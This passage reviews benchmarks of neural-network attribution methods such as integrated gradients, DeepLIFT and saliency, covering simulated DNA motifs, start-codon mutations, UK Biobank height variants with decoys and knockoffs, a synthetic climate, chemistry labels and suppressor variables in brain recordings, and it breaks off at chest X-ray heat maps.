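The usual simulated DNA has motifs scattered at random among random letters, which is much simpler than a genome. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2021), built theirs from real open DNA in five human cell lines:

1. They searched 400-letter stretches of open DNA for motifs that were more common there than in DNA open only in other cell types.
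2. They shuffled each open sequence, keeping the counts of neighbouring letter pairs, and put the motifs back at their original positions.
3. For each negative, they shuffled a randomly chosen positive sequence as the background and inserted the motifs from a real negative.
4. They searched all the results again, to mark any motifs that the shuffling had created by chance.

Positives and negatives have similar GC content, so a network can't tell them apart by composition. Negatives contain motifs too, so the network has to learn which motif combinations and positions matter. Prakash and colleagues adapted two existing convolutional networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, to each cell line. They then tested 19 variants of six types of attribution method on 10,000 sequences per cell line, checking whether letters inside motifs had larger absolute scores than letters outside.

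DeepLIFT tended to do best and ISM second best. The methods did better on DeepSEA, which was also the more accurate network. Grad-CAM did poorly, especially on DeepSEA. It averages the gradient of each pattern detector over all positions, so it gives a motif the same weight at the edge of a sequence as in the middle, though real motifs often matter more in the middle. An earlier study found that a variant of Grad-CAM worked well on simple simulated DNA, where one short motif determined the correct answer.

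Integrated gradients (IG) sometimes did worse than gradient times input, even though Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to handle saturation. Results were almost the same with 10 steps as with 20, so a poor approximation of the integral was not the reason. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the cause is the straight-line path from baseline to input. Halfway along this path, every position where the baseline and input differ is half one letter and half another, and the network has never seen such an input.

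A small example shows how this creates false scores. Take a network that includes the term

10 × (A at position 1) × (G at position 1) × (T at position 2)

No real sequence has both an A and a G at position 1, so the term is always zero and affects no prediction. Suppose the baseline has an A at position 1 and no T at position 2, while the input has a G and a T. At a point α along the line, the three factors are 1 − α, α and α, so the term is above zero everywhere between the ends. IG gives the A a score of −3.33, and the G and the T 1.67 each. Position 1 therefore gets a total of −1.67 and position 2 gets 1.67, even though the term affects no prediction. Gradient times input gives all three a score of 0, because it measures slopes only at the real sequence. The gradient correction of Majdandzic and colleagues leaves each position's total unchanged when the baseline is a real sequence.

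Prakash and colleagues checked the network's output along the straight lines from baseline to input for one cell line, A549. The output did not move smoothly from the baseline's value to the input's, and at some points it moved further from the input's. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not rerun IG along a path of more realistic inputs. Jha and colleagues tried such paths for RNA splicing and found that a good baseline gave most of the benefit.

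The choice of baseline mattered here as well. DeepLIFT with shuffled copies of the sequence consistently beat DeepLIFT with all zeros or with background letter frequencies. Scores improved with more copies up to about 20, the number Prakash and colleagues' results support. The RevealCancel rule made much less difference than the baseline. For a 400-letter sequence, DeepLIFT with 20 baselines takes about 20 passes, IG with 20 steps and 20 baselines takes 400, and ISM takes 1,200. Another option is to report scores under more than one baseline. *Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning* does this for SHAP, using all zeros and the training sequences.

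Prakash and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why ISM ranked second. Changing one letter may be too little to break a motif, which would be a fault of the method. Alternatively, some planted motifs may have no effect because they lack the right neighbours. In that case, ISM's low scores for them would be correct, and DeepLIFT's higher rank would reflect agreement with the simulation more than faithfulness to the network.

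### Mutations that flip a prediction

Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, used mutations instead of planted motifs to find which letters matter to a network. Their network takes 203 letters and predicts whether the ATG at position 61 is a start codon, the place where a cell begins to translate a gene's message into protein. It does not predict binding. They took 1,195 true start sites that the network had classified correctly and made every possible single-letter change outside the ATG, 717,000 in all. Of these, 18,682 flipped the prediction.

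For each flipped sequence, they computed scores with seven methods and checked whether the highest score fell in the mutated codon (three letters that code for one part of a protein). For mutations in the Kozak sequence, the ten-letter pattern around the start codon, the highest score could fall anywhere in the pattern. The last column below gives the rate expected from choosing a position at random.

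| Mutation | LRP | IG | DeepLIFT | Kernel SHAP | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the Kozak sequence | 46.7% | 46.0% | 32.8% | 13.3% | 5% |
| After the start, creating a stop codon | 97.9% | 96.5% | 96.7% | 11.4% | 1.5% |
| After the start, any other | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| All flips | 45.1% | 44.3% | 41.9% | 7.0% | – |

A stop codon ends the protein, so one soon after the start is strong evidence against a real start site. The good methods found these stop codons almost every time. For other mutations after the start, all seven methods performed close to chance. Ozbulak and colleagues recommend LRP, but its lead over IG is under one percentage point, which is a weak reason to prefer it.

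The test may be too strict, so the near-chance rate doesn't necessarily mean the methods fail badly. Suppose a sequence has log-odds of 0.2 for being a start site, and a mutation lowers them by 0.3 and flips the prediction. If a weak Kozak sequence already contributes −2, a faithful method should give the Kozak sequence the highest score, not the mutation. A stop codon passes the test because its effect outweighs everything else. A fairer test would compare the score at the mutated letter with the size of the change in the prediction.

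### Which part failed

Much of the poor performance in these studies may be due to the choice of network and training data. All three networks in the audit were foundation models, and *DART-Eval* (2024) found that models pretrained on DNA without annotations performed inconsistently on regulatory tasks and, on most of them, offered no compelling gain over simpler models. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, add that earlier evaluations favouring such models used relatively simple benchmark datasets and baselines. Motif catalogues such as that of Liu and colleagues come from a different kind of network, to which the audit's figures may not apply.

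*A comprehensive benchmark and guide for sequence-function interpretable deep learning models* (2025) tested several architectures and DNA foundation models on 369 ATAC-seq datasets under different training strategies. It found that the best architecture and interpretability method depended on the situation. Negatives from naturally inactive regions worked better than synthetic ones. The SP1 example is a reason to match GC content, which is easiest with shuffled sequences, but those are synthetic. Real inactive regions chosen to match the positives' GC content would meet both requirements.

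| Finding | Most likely source | A check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlations below 0.4 | The yardstick, in part | Compare top positions only, among methods that explain the same output |
| Deletion areas near 1 for SP1 and TBP | The yardstick | Rank by signed score and replace letters with random ones |
| No overlap with SP1 and TBP sites | The network and its negatives, with gaps in the list of sites | Replace the listed site with random letters and rerun the network |
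| IG below gradient times input | The method | Rerun IG along a path of realistic sequences |
| ISM below DeepLIFT on planted motifs | The method or the yardstick | Change several neighbouring letters at once |
| Missed mutations that create no stop codon | The yardstick, mostly | Compare the size of the score with the size of the change |

The check matters most for SP1 and TBP, where the results look worst for attribution. It takes two forward passes per sequence, or 3,616 for the 1,808 SP1 sequences with a listed site. If replacing the site lowers the prediction but the scores missed the site, the attribution method is at fault. If the prediction stays the same, the network probably does not depend on the site. But SP1 sites often come in groups and may be redundant, so the researcher should replace every match to the motif in the sequence before drawing that conclusion.

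## Attributions for models that predict height from genetic variants

Zhou and colleagues judged attribution scores against binding sites that their networks may never have used. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, tried to avoid this problem by adding artificial variants to real genetic data. Some were correlated with people's height, and others were shuffled copies of real variants with no link to height. A good method should give high scores to the first group and low scores to the second.

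### The height data and the association test

A single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a position in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. The network takes a person's counts (0, 1 or 2) of the less common letter at more than half a million SNPs and predicts their height.

The data came from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health records of about 500,000 people who joined at ages 40 to 69. Reynolds and Pan kept unrelated participants who identified as white British, about 300,000 people. They removed the part of height that age and sex predict, then trained networks with three hidden layers on 80% of the participants. They computed attribution scores for a test group of about 33,000.

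Geneticists usually study such data with a genome-wide association test, which examines one SNP at a time. The test fits a straight line to height against the number of copies and computes how likely a trend at least that strong would be if the SNP had no link to height. Reynolds and Pan also ranked the SNPs this way, as a comparison for the networks. Since neighbouring variants are correlated, a SNP can show a trend because it sits near a variant that affects height. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* describes cases where the SNP itself is the cause as rare exceptions.

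The benchmark covered saliency, IG, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, each with and without SmoothGrad. If Aᵢⱼ is the score of SNP j for person i, the SNP's overall score is its average size over the N test participants:

Sⱼ = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Aᵢⱼ|

### Recall of 400 planted variants

Reynolds and Pan planted 100 SNPs of each of four kinds:

- **Additive:** each copy changes height by the same amount.
- **Dominant:** one copy has the same effect as two.
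- **Recessive:** only two copies have an effect.
- **Interacting (epistatic):** the SNPs form 50 pairs, and the effect of each depends on its partner.

They did not change anyone's height. For the first three kinds, they generated genotypes from the heights, starting from

z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where y is height, e is random noise and ρ is a target correlation between 0.018 and 0.070. They then cut z into 0, 1 or 2 copies. The less common letter had a frequency of 5% to 20%.

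Recall is the fraction of planted SNPs of one kind that are among the k highest-scoring SNPs. The table uses the top 1%, so k is 5,530.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| IG, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| The same three with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
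| Association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The additive SNPs were an easy test. Based on its squared target correlation, each explains 0.03% to 0.5% of the variation in height, although cutting z into whole copies lowers this somewhat. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* cites a study of 5.4 million people that found 12,111 independent SNPs associated with height. Even if these SNPs explained all the variation in height, each would explain only 0.008% on average. Perfect recall of the planted SNPs is therefore weak evidence that the methods would find a typical real one.

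The association test does badly on recessive effects because it fits a straight line. Suppose a letter has a frequency of 10%, so 81% of people have no copy, 18% have one and 1% have two. If two copies add 1 cm and one copy adds nothing, the best line rises by 0.1 cm per copy and accounts for 18% of the variation due to the SNP. If the SNP is dominant, so that one or two copies add 1 cm, the line rises by 0.9 cm per copy and accounts for 95%.

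For the interacting pairs, Reynolds and Pan kept each SNP's own correlation with height below 0.01, so the association test had almost no signal to detect. A gradient can still respond to these pairs. Suppose both SNPs of a pair have a frequency of 10% and the model computes (g₁ − 0.2) × (g₂ − 0.2), where g₁ and g₂ are the numbers of copies. The gradient for g₁ is g₂ − 0.2, which is −0.2 for 81% of people, 0.8 for 18% and 1.8 for 1%. These gradients average to zero, but their absolute values average 0.32, so the absolute value in the formula for Sⱼ preserves the signal. The score does not identify the partner SNP, or even show that the effect is an interaction.

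As with planted motifs, either the network or the attribution method may cause low recall. All the methods explained the same network, so the gap between 0.01 and 0.24 for recessive SNPs must come from the methods. The best method missed 76 recessive SNPs, and nobody knows how many of those the network had learned.

There is a hint that the network had learned few of the interacting SNPs. Saliency's recall was 0.20 at the top 1%, 0.23 at the top 5% and 0.28 at the top 10%. If the network had learned 20 of the 100 SNPs and the other 80 were ranked at random, the expected recall would be 0.20, 0.23 and 0.27. The agreement may not extend further down the ranking, since the methods' recall at the top 20% was 0.43 to 0.51 and this calculation gives 0.35.

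A researcher could settle the question by querying the model directly. For each of 1,000 participants, they could set a planted SNP to 0, 1 and 2 copies, or a pair of SNPs to each of its nine combinations, and record the predictions. Doing this for the recessive SNPs and the pairs takes 750,000 passes, about as many as 20-step IG on the whole test group.

### Why three methods lost the dominant variants

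Reynolds and Pan attribute the gains from SmoothGrad to less noise in the gradients. Another possible explanation is their baseline, which gave every SNP its most common genotype, though this is an inference from the formulas that they did not test. At the planted frequencies, 64% to 90% of people have no copy of a SNP's less common allele, so they match the baseline. IG, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP multiply by the difference from the baseline, so they give these people a score of exactly zero for that SNP. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the page for the software they used, describes a zero score as no contribution from the feature, but here it means only that the person has the most common genotype.

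With SmoothGrad, the difference between input and baseline is no longer zero, because Captum, the library used, adds noise only to the input. By default, Captum averages the attributions from five noisy copies of the input, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The article does not state the settings used.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a linear model with one rare SNP and one common SNP. The last row shows how much each SNP makes the predictions vary between people.

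| Average size of the score | Frequency 6%, slope 1 | Frequency 30%, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| IG, commonest genotype as baseline | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| IG, average genotype as baseline | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IG with SmoothGrad, 5 copies | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| IG with SmoothGrad, 500 copies | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation of the SNP's contribution | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The rare SNP has more influence on the predictions, but integrated gradients (IG) ranks it second. Averaging IG over five noisy copies of each input restores the right order because the noise does not fully cancel, and the leftover noise gives every participant a score in proportion to the slope. With 500 copies, the leftover noise nearly vanishes and the wrong order returns.

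The results fit this account for the dominant SNPs. The three methods that multiply by the difference had almost identical recall, and saliency, which does not, lost almost no recall. If noisy gradients were the problem, SmoothGrad should also have helped saliency, but it changed saliency's recall by at most 0.01. The account is incomplete for recessive SNPs, where smoothed IG did better than saliency (0.24 against 0.16), possibly because the slope of a recessive effect grows with the number of allele copies. Noise that raises the count then also raises the slope, so the effects of upward and downward noise do not cancel. Rerunning the benchmark with many more noisy copies of each input would test the account without retraining. If the account is right, recall for dominant SNPs should fall.

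*A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* uses an average genotype as the baseline with the same four methods. This baseline also removes the ties, but it only partly removes the disadvantage of rare SNPs.

Saliency has the opposite bias. A SNP with a frequency of 6% needs a slope 1.9 times as steep as one with a frequency of 30% to have the same correlation with height. All the planted SNPs had frequencies of 20% or less, which favors saliency. Planting common SNPs as well would make the comparison fairer.

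### Precision from shuffled decoys

To estimate how many high-scoring SNPs are false alarms, Reynolds and Pan trained a network on the real SNPs together with an equal number of decoys. They made the decoys by shuffling genotypes between participants, so each decoy has the same letter frequency as a real SNP but no link to height. If real SNPs without a link to height reach the top k as often as decoys do, the decoys there show how many of the real ones are false:

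precisionₖ = 1 − (decoys in the top k ÷ real SNPs in the top k)

The top 1% now holds 11,703 SNPs. Saliency's precision of 0.9159 corresponds to 908 decoys and 10,795 real SNPs (1 − 908/10,795 = 0.9159). By this estimate, about 908 of the real SNPs are false alarms. IG's precision was 0.768, with about 2,205 decoys. IG, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP reached about 0.85 when combined with SmoothGrad. At the top 20%, the methods' precision was 0.24 to 0.36. A random ranking would have a precision of 0.

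The estimate depends on decoys being as likely to get a high score as real SNPs that don't affect height. Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2019), in *Rejoinder*, explain why shuffled decoys don't meet this condition when variables are correlated. In their example, X₁ affects the outcome, and X₂ doesn't but has a correlation of 0.5 with X₁. X₂ then has a covariance of 0.5 with the outcome, while its shuffled copy has a covariance of almost zero. A network that puts some weight on X₂ will score it above its decoy, and the formula will count it as a true discovery.

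Whether this is an error depends on the claim. *Null-free False Discovery Rate Control Using Decoy Permutations* (2018) argues that correlation matters much less when researchers test variables one by one than when they try to select the important ones. Saliency's 0.92 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of top SNPs that carry some information about height, but it does not show that 92% of them affect height.

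Shuffling also breaks links that come from ancestry. If a letter is more common in a region where people are taller for other reasons, it predicts height without affecting it, while its shuffled decoy does not predict height. *Identification of putative causal loci in whole-genome sequencing data via knockoff statistics* describes principal components and mixed models as the standard corrections. Reynolds and Pan limited the problem by using only white British participants, but they did not apply these corrections to the networks.

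### Knockoffs as better decoys

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that keeps its correlations with all the other variables. In the example above, the knockoff of X₂ also has a correlation of 0.5 with X₁ and a covariance of 0.5 with the outcome, which makes it a fair control for X₂.

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, compare each variable with its own knockoff. They fit a model to both and set W to the larger of the two importance values, with a plus sign if the original's is larger and a minus sign if the knockoff's is. For a variable that doesn't belong in the model, the two signs are equally likely. The number of variables with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many of those at or above t are false:

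estimated false share = (number with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t)

If 100 variables have W of at least t and 8 have W of −t or less, the estimated share of false discoveries is 8%. The researcher picks the smallest t that keeps this estimate below a chosen limit. Barber and Candès prove that adding 1 to the numerator of the estimate keeps the expected share of false discoveries within the limit for linear models with normally distributed noise. Sesia and colleagues point out that the filter works with any measure of importance, so it would work with attribution scores. *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) builds a neural network around the idea, and Reynolds and Pan mention it as a possible substitute for their decoys.

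Knockoffs cannot separate SNPs that are nearly identical in the data, because their knockoffs are nearly identical to them too. Sesia and colleagues see this as a limit of the data and recommend testing such SNPs as a group.

The correction can be large. *BIGKnock* tested genes against nine diseases and other yes-or-no traits in UK Biobank. A conventional test found 2,295 associations, of which only 1,349 remained significant with knockoffs, despite a more liberal threshold. The paper attributes part of the drop to false positives caused by correlated variants. Because the test covered whole genes, this figure can't be used directly to correct the 0.92.

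Reynolds and Pan chose shuffling because knockoffs take far more computation at this scale. Knockoffs are still feasible, since *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome* reports a knockoff analysis of 350,000 British participants in the same database. In *It's a wrap*, Chu, He and Sabatti (2026) describe a version that works from ordinary association results and takes less than 15 minutes per trait on one processor. This version would not work directly for a neural network, which needs a knockoff genotype for every person. Generating these genotypes requires a complex statistical model of how people inherit stretches of DNA, but researchers could reuse them for many networks.

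### Ten networks and the composite score

The third measure is how much a SNP's score varies across ten networks trained with different random starting weights and participant orders. For each SNP, Reynolds and Pan divided the standard deviation of its ten scores by their mean. The median over all SNPs ranged from 0.38 for saliency to 0.46 for IG. A SNP with a mean score of 1 and a variation of 0.4 would typically score between 0.6 and 1.4.

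The median describes a typical SNP among half a million, not the top-ranked SNPs. *GRIP2* (2026), a study of knockoffs with neural networks, measures how much the selected sets of features overlap between runs, which is closer to what a geneticist needs. All ten networks were also trained on the same participants, so a chance correlation with height among them could raise a SNP's score in every network. Because the scores are absolute values, a SNP that raises predicted height in one network and lowers it in another can still look stable.

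The composite score is the geometric mean of recall, precision and a stability score. The stability score halves each time the variation grows by the median variation of the eight method versions.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Stability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.585 | 0.916 | 0.538 | 0.661 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 0.610 | 0.851 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.400 | 0.768 | 0.478 | 0.528 |

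Saliency had the best precision and stability, although smoothed DeepLIFT had slightly better recall. Saliency's lead over unsmoothed DeepLIFT comes mostly from recall, especially of dominant SNPs, which the baseline of most common genotypes probably hid. Its lead of 0.02 over smoothed DeepLIFT is too small to support a recommendation. Recall and precision each came from a single network, so it is unknown how much they would change with another training run.

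### The network behind the scores

The main text gives no figure for how well the networks predicted height in the test group. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict 28 traits in UK Biobank. With genetic inputs alone, the networks performed 93.2% as well as existing linear scores. Most of those traits were cancers, so the result may not carry over to height. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* reports that a network predicted type 1 diabetes better than a linear model did.

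Kelemen and colleagues also simulated traits with purely additive effects, and networks that could learn interactions still outperformed networks that could not by 3.7%. They think the networks used correlated neighbours to estimate the additive effects better. An apparent interaction between two real SNPs may therefore reflect only additive effects. The planted pairs have no correlated neighbours, so they avoid this complication and are easier to interpret than real pairs.

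None of the three measures tests faithfulness directly. Reynolds and Pan rejected remove-and-retrain (ROAR) because it would take too much computation for so many SNPs. Training five networks at each of five removal levels for their eight method versions would have required 200 more networks, compared with twelve in the main benchmark. A deletion test needs no retraining. The ancestry study ran a similar test by corrupting high-scoring and low-scoring SNPs and comparing the loss of accuracy. For height, a researcher could set the top SNPs to their most common genotype and compare the loss of accuracy with that from doing the same to random SNPs of similar frequency. Each step would take about 33,000 forward passes per method, and every replacement genotype would have appeared in the training data.

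## Attributions in climate science, chemistry, neuroimaging and medicine

In the height benchmark, Reynolds and Pan knew the right answer only for the variants they had planted. Climate scientists have built a test in which they know the correct score of every input, and chemists have come close to this with molecules. Brain researchers and doctors seldom know the right answer, and their tests have revealed different problems.

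### A synthetic climate with known contributions

Climate researchers train networks to predict a region's climate from maps of sea surface temperature, and use attribution maps to see which parts of the ocean matter. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) replaced the real climate with a formula. Each input is an artificial world map with 458 ocean cells, and each cell's value is how far the sea there departs from its usual temperature for the time of year. Collecting a million real monthly maps would take 83,000 years, so they generated a million artificial ones, copying the correlations between cells from real observations.

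The quantity to predict is a sum over the cells:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each Cᵢ is a piecewise-linear function with several bends that equals zero when the sea is at its usual temperature. Because the cells do not interact, the true contribution of cell i, relative to an all-zeros baseline, is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). A network with six hidden layers, trained on 900,000 of the maps, explained just over 99% of the variation in y on the other 100,000, while linear regression explained 65%.

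The researchers then measured how well each method's map correlated with the true contributions.

| Method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| IG, gradient times input, occlusion (setting one cell to zero), basic LRP | about 0.8 |
| Gradient times input, applied to the linear regression | about 0.55 |
| Saliency and SmoothGrad | about 0 |

Saliency and SmoothGrad could score zero even if they described the network accurately. If the contribution Cᵢ were simply βᵢxᵢ, the gradient would be βᵢ. Sea temperatures are above their usual value about as often as below it, so the gradient and the contribution would have opposite signs about half the time. Even a perfect gradient map of a linear climate would therefore have a correlation of about zero, on average, with the true contributions. Mamalakis and colleagues accordingly treat the gradient as a useful measure of sensitivity, but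 not of contribution.

One popular variant of LRP, which passes back only positive signals, failed in a more worrying way because it gives every cell the same sign as the prediction. In one example with a positive prediction, it marked the entire Atlantic as raising the prediction when the Atlantic was lowering it.

Even the best methods had correlations with the truth below 1, probably because of errors in the network. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the network only approximates the formula. If it had learned the formula exactly, occlusion would return Cᵢ(xᵢ) for every cell and correlate perfectly with the truth. Correlation between neighbouring cells probably adds to the error. Suppose y depends only on cell 1, and cell 2 has a correlation of 0.98 with it. A model that gives each cell half the weight explains 99% of the variation in y but attributes half of the effect to cell 2.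 Real climate records are far shorter than a million maps, so networks trained on them probably locate the causes less well.

The benchmark leaves out the two conditions that cause the most trouble for IG. Its cells never interact, so it has no equivalent of two redundant binding sites, and the usual sea temperature is a natural baseline, which DNA lacks. The result is good evidence for IG on roughly additive problems but little evidence about its performance on other problems. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends this work to convolutional networks that classify synthetic images by the shapes in them. It tests whether the methods get the sign of each pattern's contribution right, which the paper describes as often overlooked.

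### How scores exposed faulty models in chemistry

Drug researchers train networks to predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein, and want to learn from them which atoms are responsible. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) used real molecules from a public database but made up the binding labels. They wrote 16 rules about functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms that recur in many molecules. For each rule, they labeled a molecule as binding if it satisfied the rule, for example by containing both a fluoride and a carbonyl group.

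For the fluoride and carbonyl rule, they balanced the data with 1,200 molecules containing both groups, 1,200 with only the fluoride, 1,200 with only the carbonyl and 1,200 with neither. They held out about 10% for testing and trained two kinds of network that treat a molecule as a set of linked atoms.

The scores came from IG with 90 steps. The baseline was a "molecule" whose features are all zero. The researchers included it in the training data, labelled as binding half the time and as not binding the other half, so the networks learned to give it a neutral prediction of 0.5. The usual all-zeros baseline for DNA, by contrast, is not in the training data.

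The attribution AUC is the probability that an atom belonging to the rule gets a higher attribution score than one that does not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model AUC is the probability that the model ranks a binding molecule above a non-binding one. The next table gives five of the 16 rules.

| Rule for binding | Model AUC, first network | Attribution AUC, first network | Attribution AUC, second network |
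|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alcohol, no fluoride and no ether | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride, unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The networks predicted almost perfectly, but for the more complicated rules the scores often fell on the wrong atoms. Either the IG scores were wrong or the networks had learned something other than the rule, the same ambiguity Zhou and colleagues faced with SP1. McCloskey and colleagues settled the question by altering molecules where the scores looked wrong. For one molecule with a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl, the network predicted a binding probability of 0.97, but some ring atoms that have no part in the rule had high scores. The researchers changed those atoms and moved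 the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20. For another molecule, it fell from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one molecule that the network misclassified in this way for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high.

The networks were therefore at fault. The database does not contain every possible molecule, so some fragments that are not part of the rule happen to correlate with it, and a network can rely on them. Accuracy on held-out molecules could not reveal this, because they came from the same database and had the same gaps. The attribution scores did reveal it, which is the clearest success for attribution in any of these fields.

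It is unclear how much the scores helped, because the paper does not give the number of alterations the researchers tried or compare them with alterations chosen without the scores. It also does not report whether the networks with high attribution AUCs withstood similar attempts.

McCloskey and colleagues turned the method into a test for real data. A chemist who suspects that a pattern causes binding relabels the molecules according to that pattern, trains a network on the new labels, and checks whether the attribution scores find the pattern. They tried it on molecules collected for the protein ADRB2. Their hypothesis was a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen, which made 934 molecules positive and 14,290 negative. The network's AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, and only the nitrogen got consistently high scores. The network still gave a binding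 probability of 0.995 to a slightly altered molecule that no longer fitted the hypothesis.

The 0.11 is hard to interpret because about 94% of the molecules were negatives, many of which may contain only part of the pattern. The altered molecule is better evidence. If the scores miss the pattern, the dataset cannot support a claim about it, but the hypothesis may still be wrong even when they find it, since the chemist wrote the labels.

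Sundararajan and colleagues report a similar discovery about the design of a network for screening drug molecules. When they applied IG, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine information about atoms and bonds, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

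Attributions on laboratory data are usually compared with expert judgement. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) used experiments that tested small molecules, called fragments, against many proteins. The high-scoring parts of the fragments clustered in the same regions of the binding site and agreed with many expert annotations. The experts made these annotations before the modelling began, so the attributions cannot have influenced them. The agreement still shows plausibility more than truth, though the clustering adds some physical evidence.

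### Suppressor variables in brain recordings

Neuroscientists often train a linear model to tell from brain recordings what a person is seeing or doing, and then read its weights as a map of the brain areas involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discuss when such a reading is justified. The difficulty appears with only two sensors. Let z be +1 when the person sees a face and −1 when they see a house. Sensor 1 picks up z plus background noise η, and sensor 2 picks up only the noise:

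x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

A model that uses only sensor 2 can do no better than guessing. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so the best model gives sensor 1 a weight of 1 and sensor 2 a weight of −1. Sensor 2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the outcome but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

The weight of −1 describes the model faithfully, since the model depends on sensor 2, as the model in the ROAR example depended on its noise feature. Suppose the person sees a house (z = −1) and the noise is 3. The sensors read 2 and 3, and the model correctly outputs −1. IG with an all-zeros baseline gives the sensors scores of 2 and −3, so the sensor with no information about faces gets the larger score in magnitude. A device that decodes what the person sees needs this weight, but it would badly mislead a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue,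 one of the cases Haufe and colleagues consider.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a more general version in which each sensor has its own noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and the noises have a correlation of c. For the best possible classifier, the suppressor's weight is c × s₁/s₂ times the size of the informative feature's weight. The table applies their formulas with their illustrative values of s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8.

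| Way of scoring | Informative sensor | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weights) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in error when the sensor's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in error when the sensor's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

The gradient gives the suppressor the larger score. Tests that remove or shuffle a feature rank the sensors correctly but still assign the suppressor some importance, because the model relies on it.

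Haufe and colleagues proposed the score in the last row, which they call an activation pattern. It measures how each feature varies with the model's output, and it gives the suppressor exactly zero. (Wilming and colleagues get 0.20 for the informative sensor because their formula counts only the noise in the covariance, but the suppressor's score is still zero.) The pattern avoids the misleading score because it describes the data. A score of zero for sensor 2 would be wrong as a description of the model, which uses that sensor.

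Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, a definition they call tentative. It works for the suppressor but fails when features affect the outcome only in combination. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the outcome be x₁ × x₂. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, so the definition counts neither as important, yet together they determine it completely. The activation pattern is also zero for both. The interacting variants that Reynolds and Pan planted are close to this case.

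*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods which credit suppressors cannot answer causal questions, because changing a suppressor can change the model's output without affecting the real-world outcome. This conclusion follows from the example, but rejecting suppressors would not be enough to make scores causal. In the pneumonia records, asthma was strongly associated with survival, so it would pass the association test even though it was not the reason the patients survived.

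It is less certain how often suppressors distort real maps. In simulations with known answers, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LRP, LIME and several other methods all assigned importance to suppressors. The paper adds that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. The formula for the weights suggests that the effect depends on how strongly the noise is correlated. With a noise correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is only 13% of the informative feature's. Brain recordings are at higher risk because nearby sensors pick up much of the same background activity.

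### Heat maps and radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps from seven attribution methods, including IG, DeepLIFT, LRP and Grad-CAM, with radiologists' outlines of disease. The networks learned to recognise ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, from images with labels but no outlines. For each combination of method and network design, the researchers averaged 30 trained networks. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew a second set to measure how well human experts agree.

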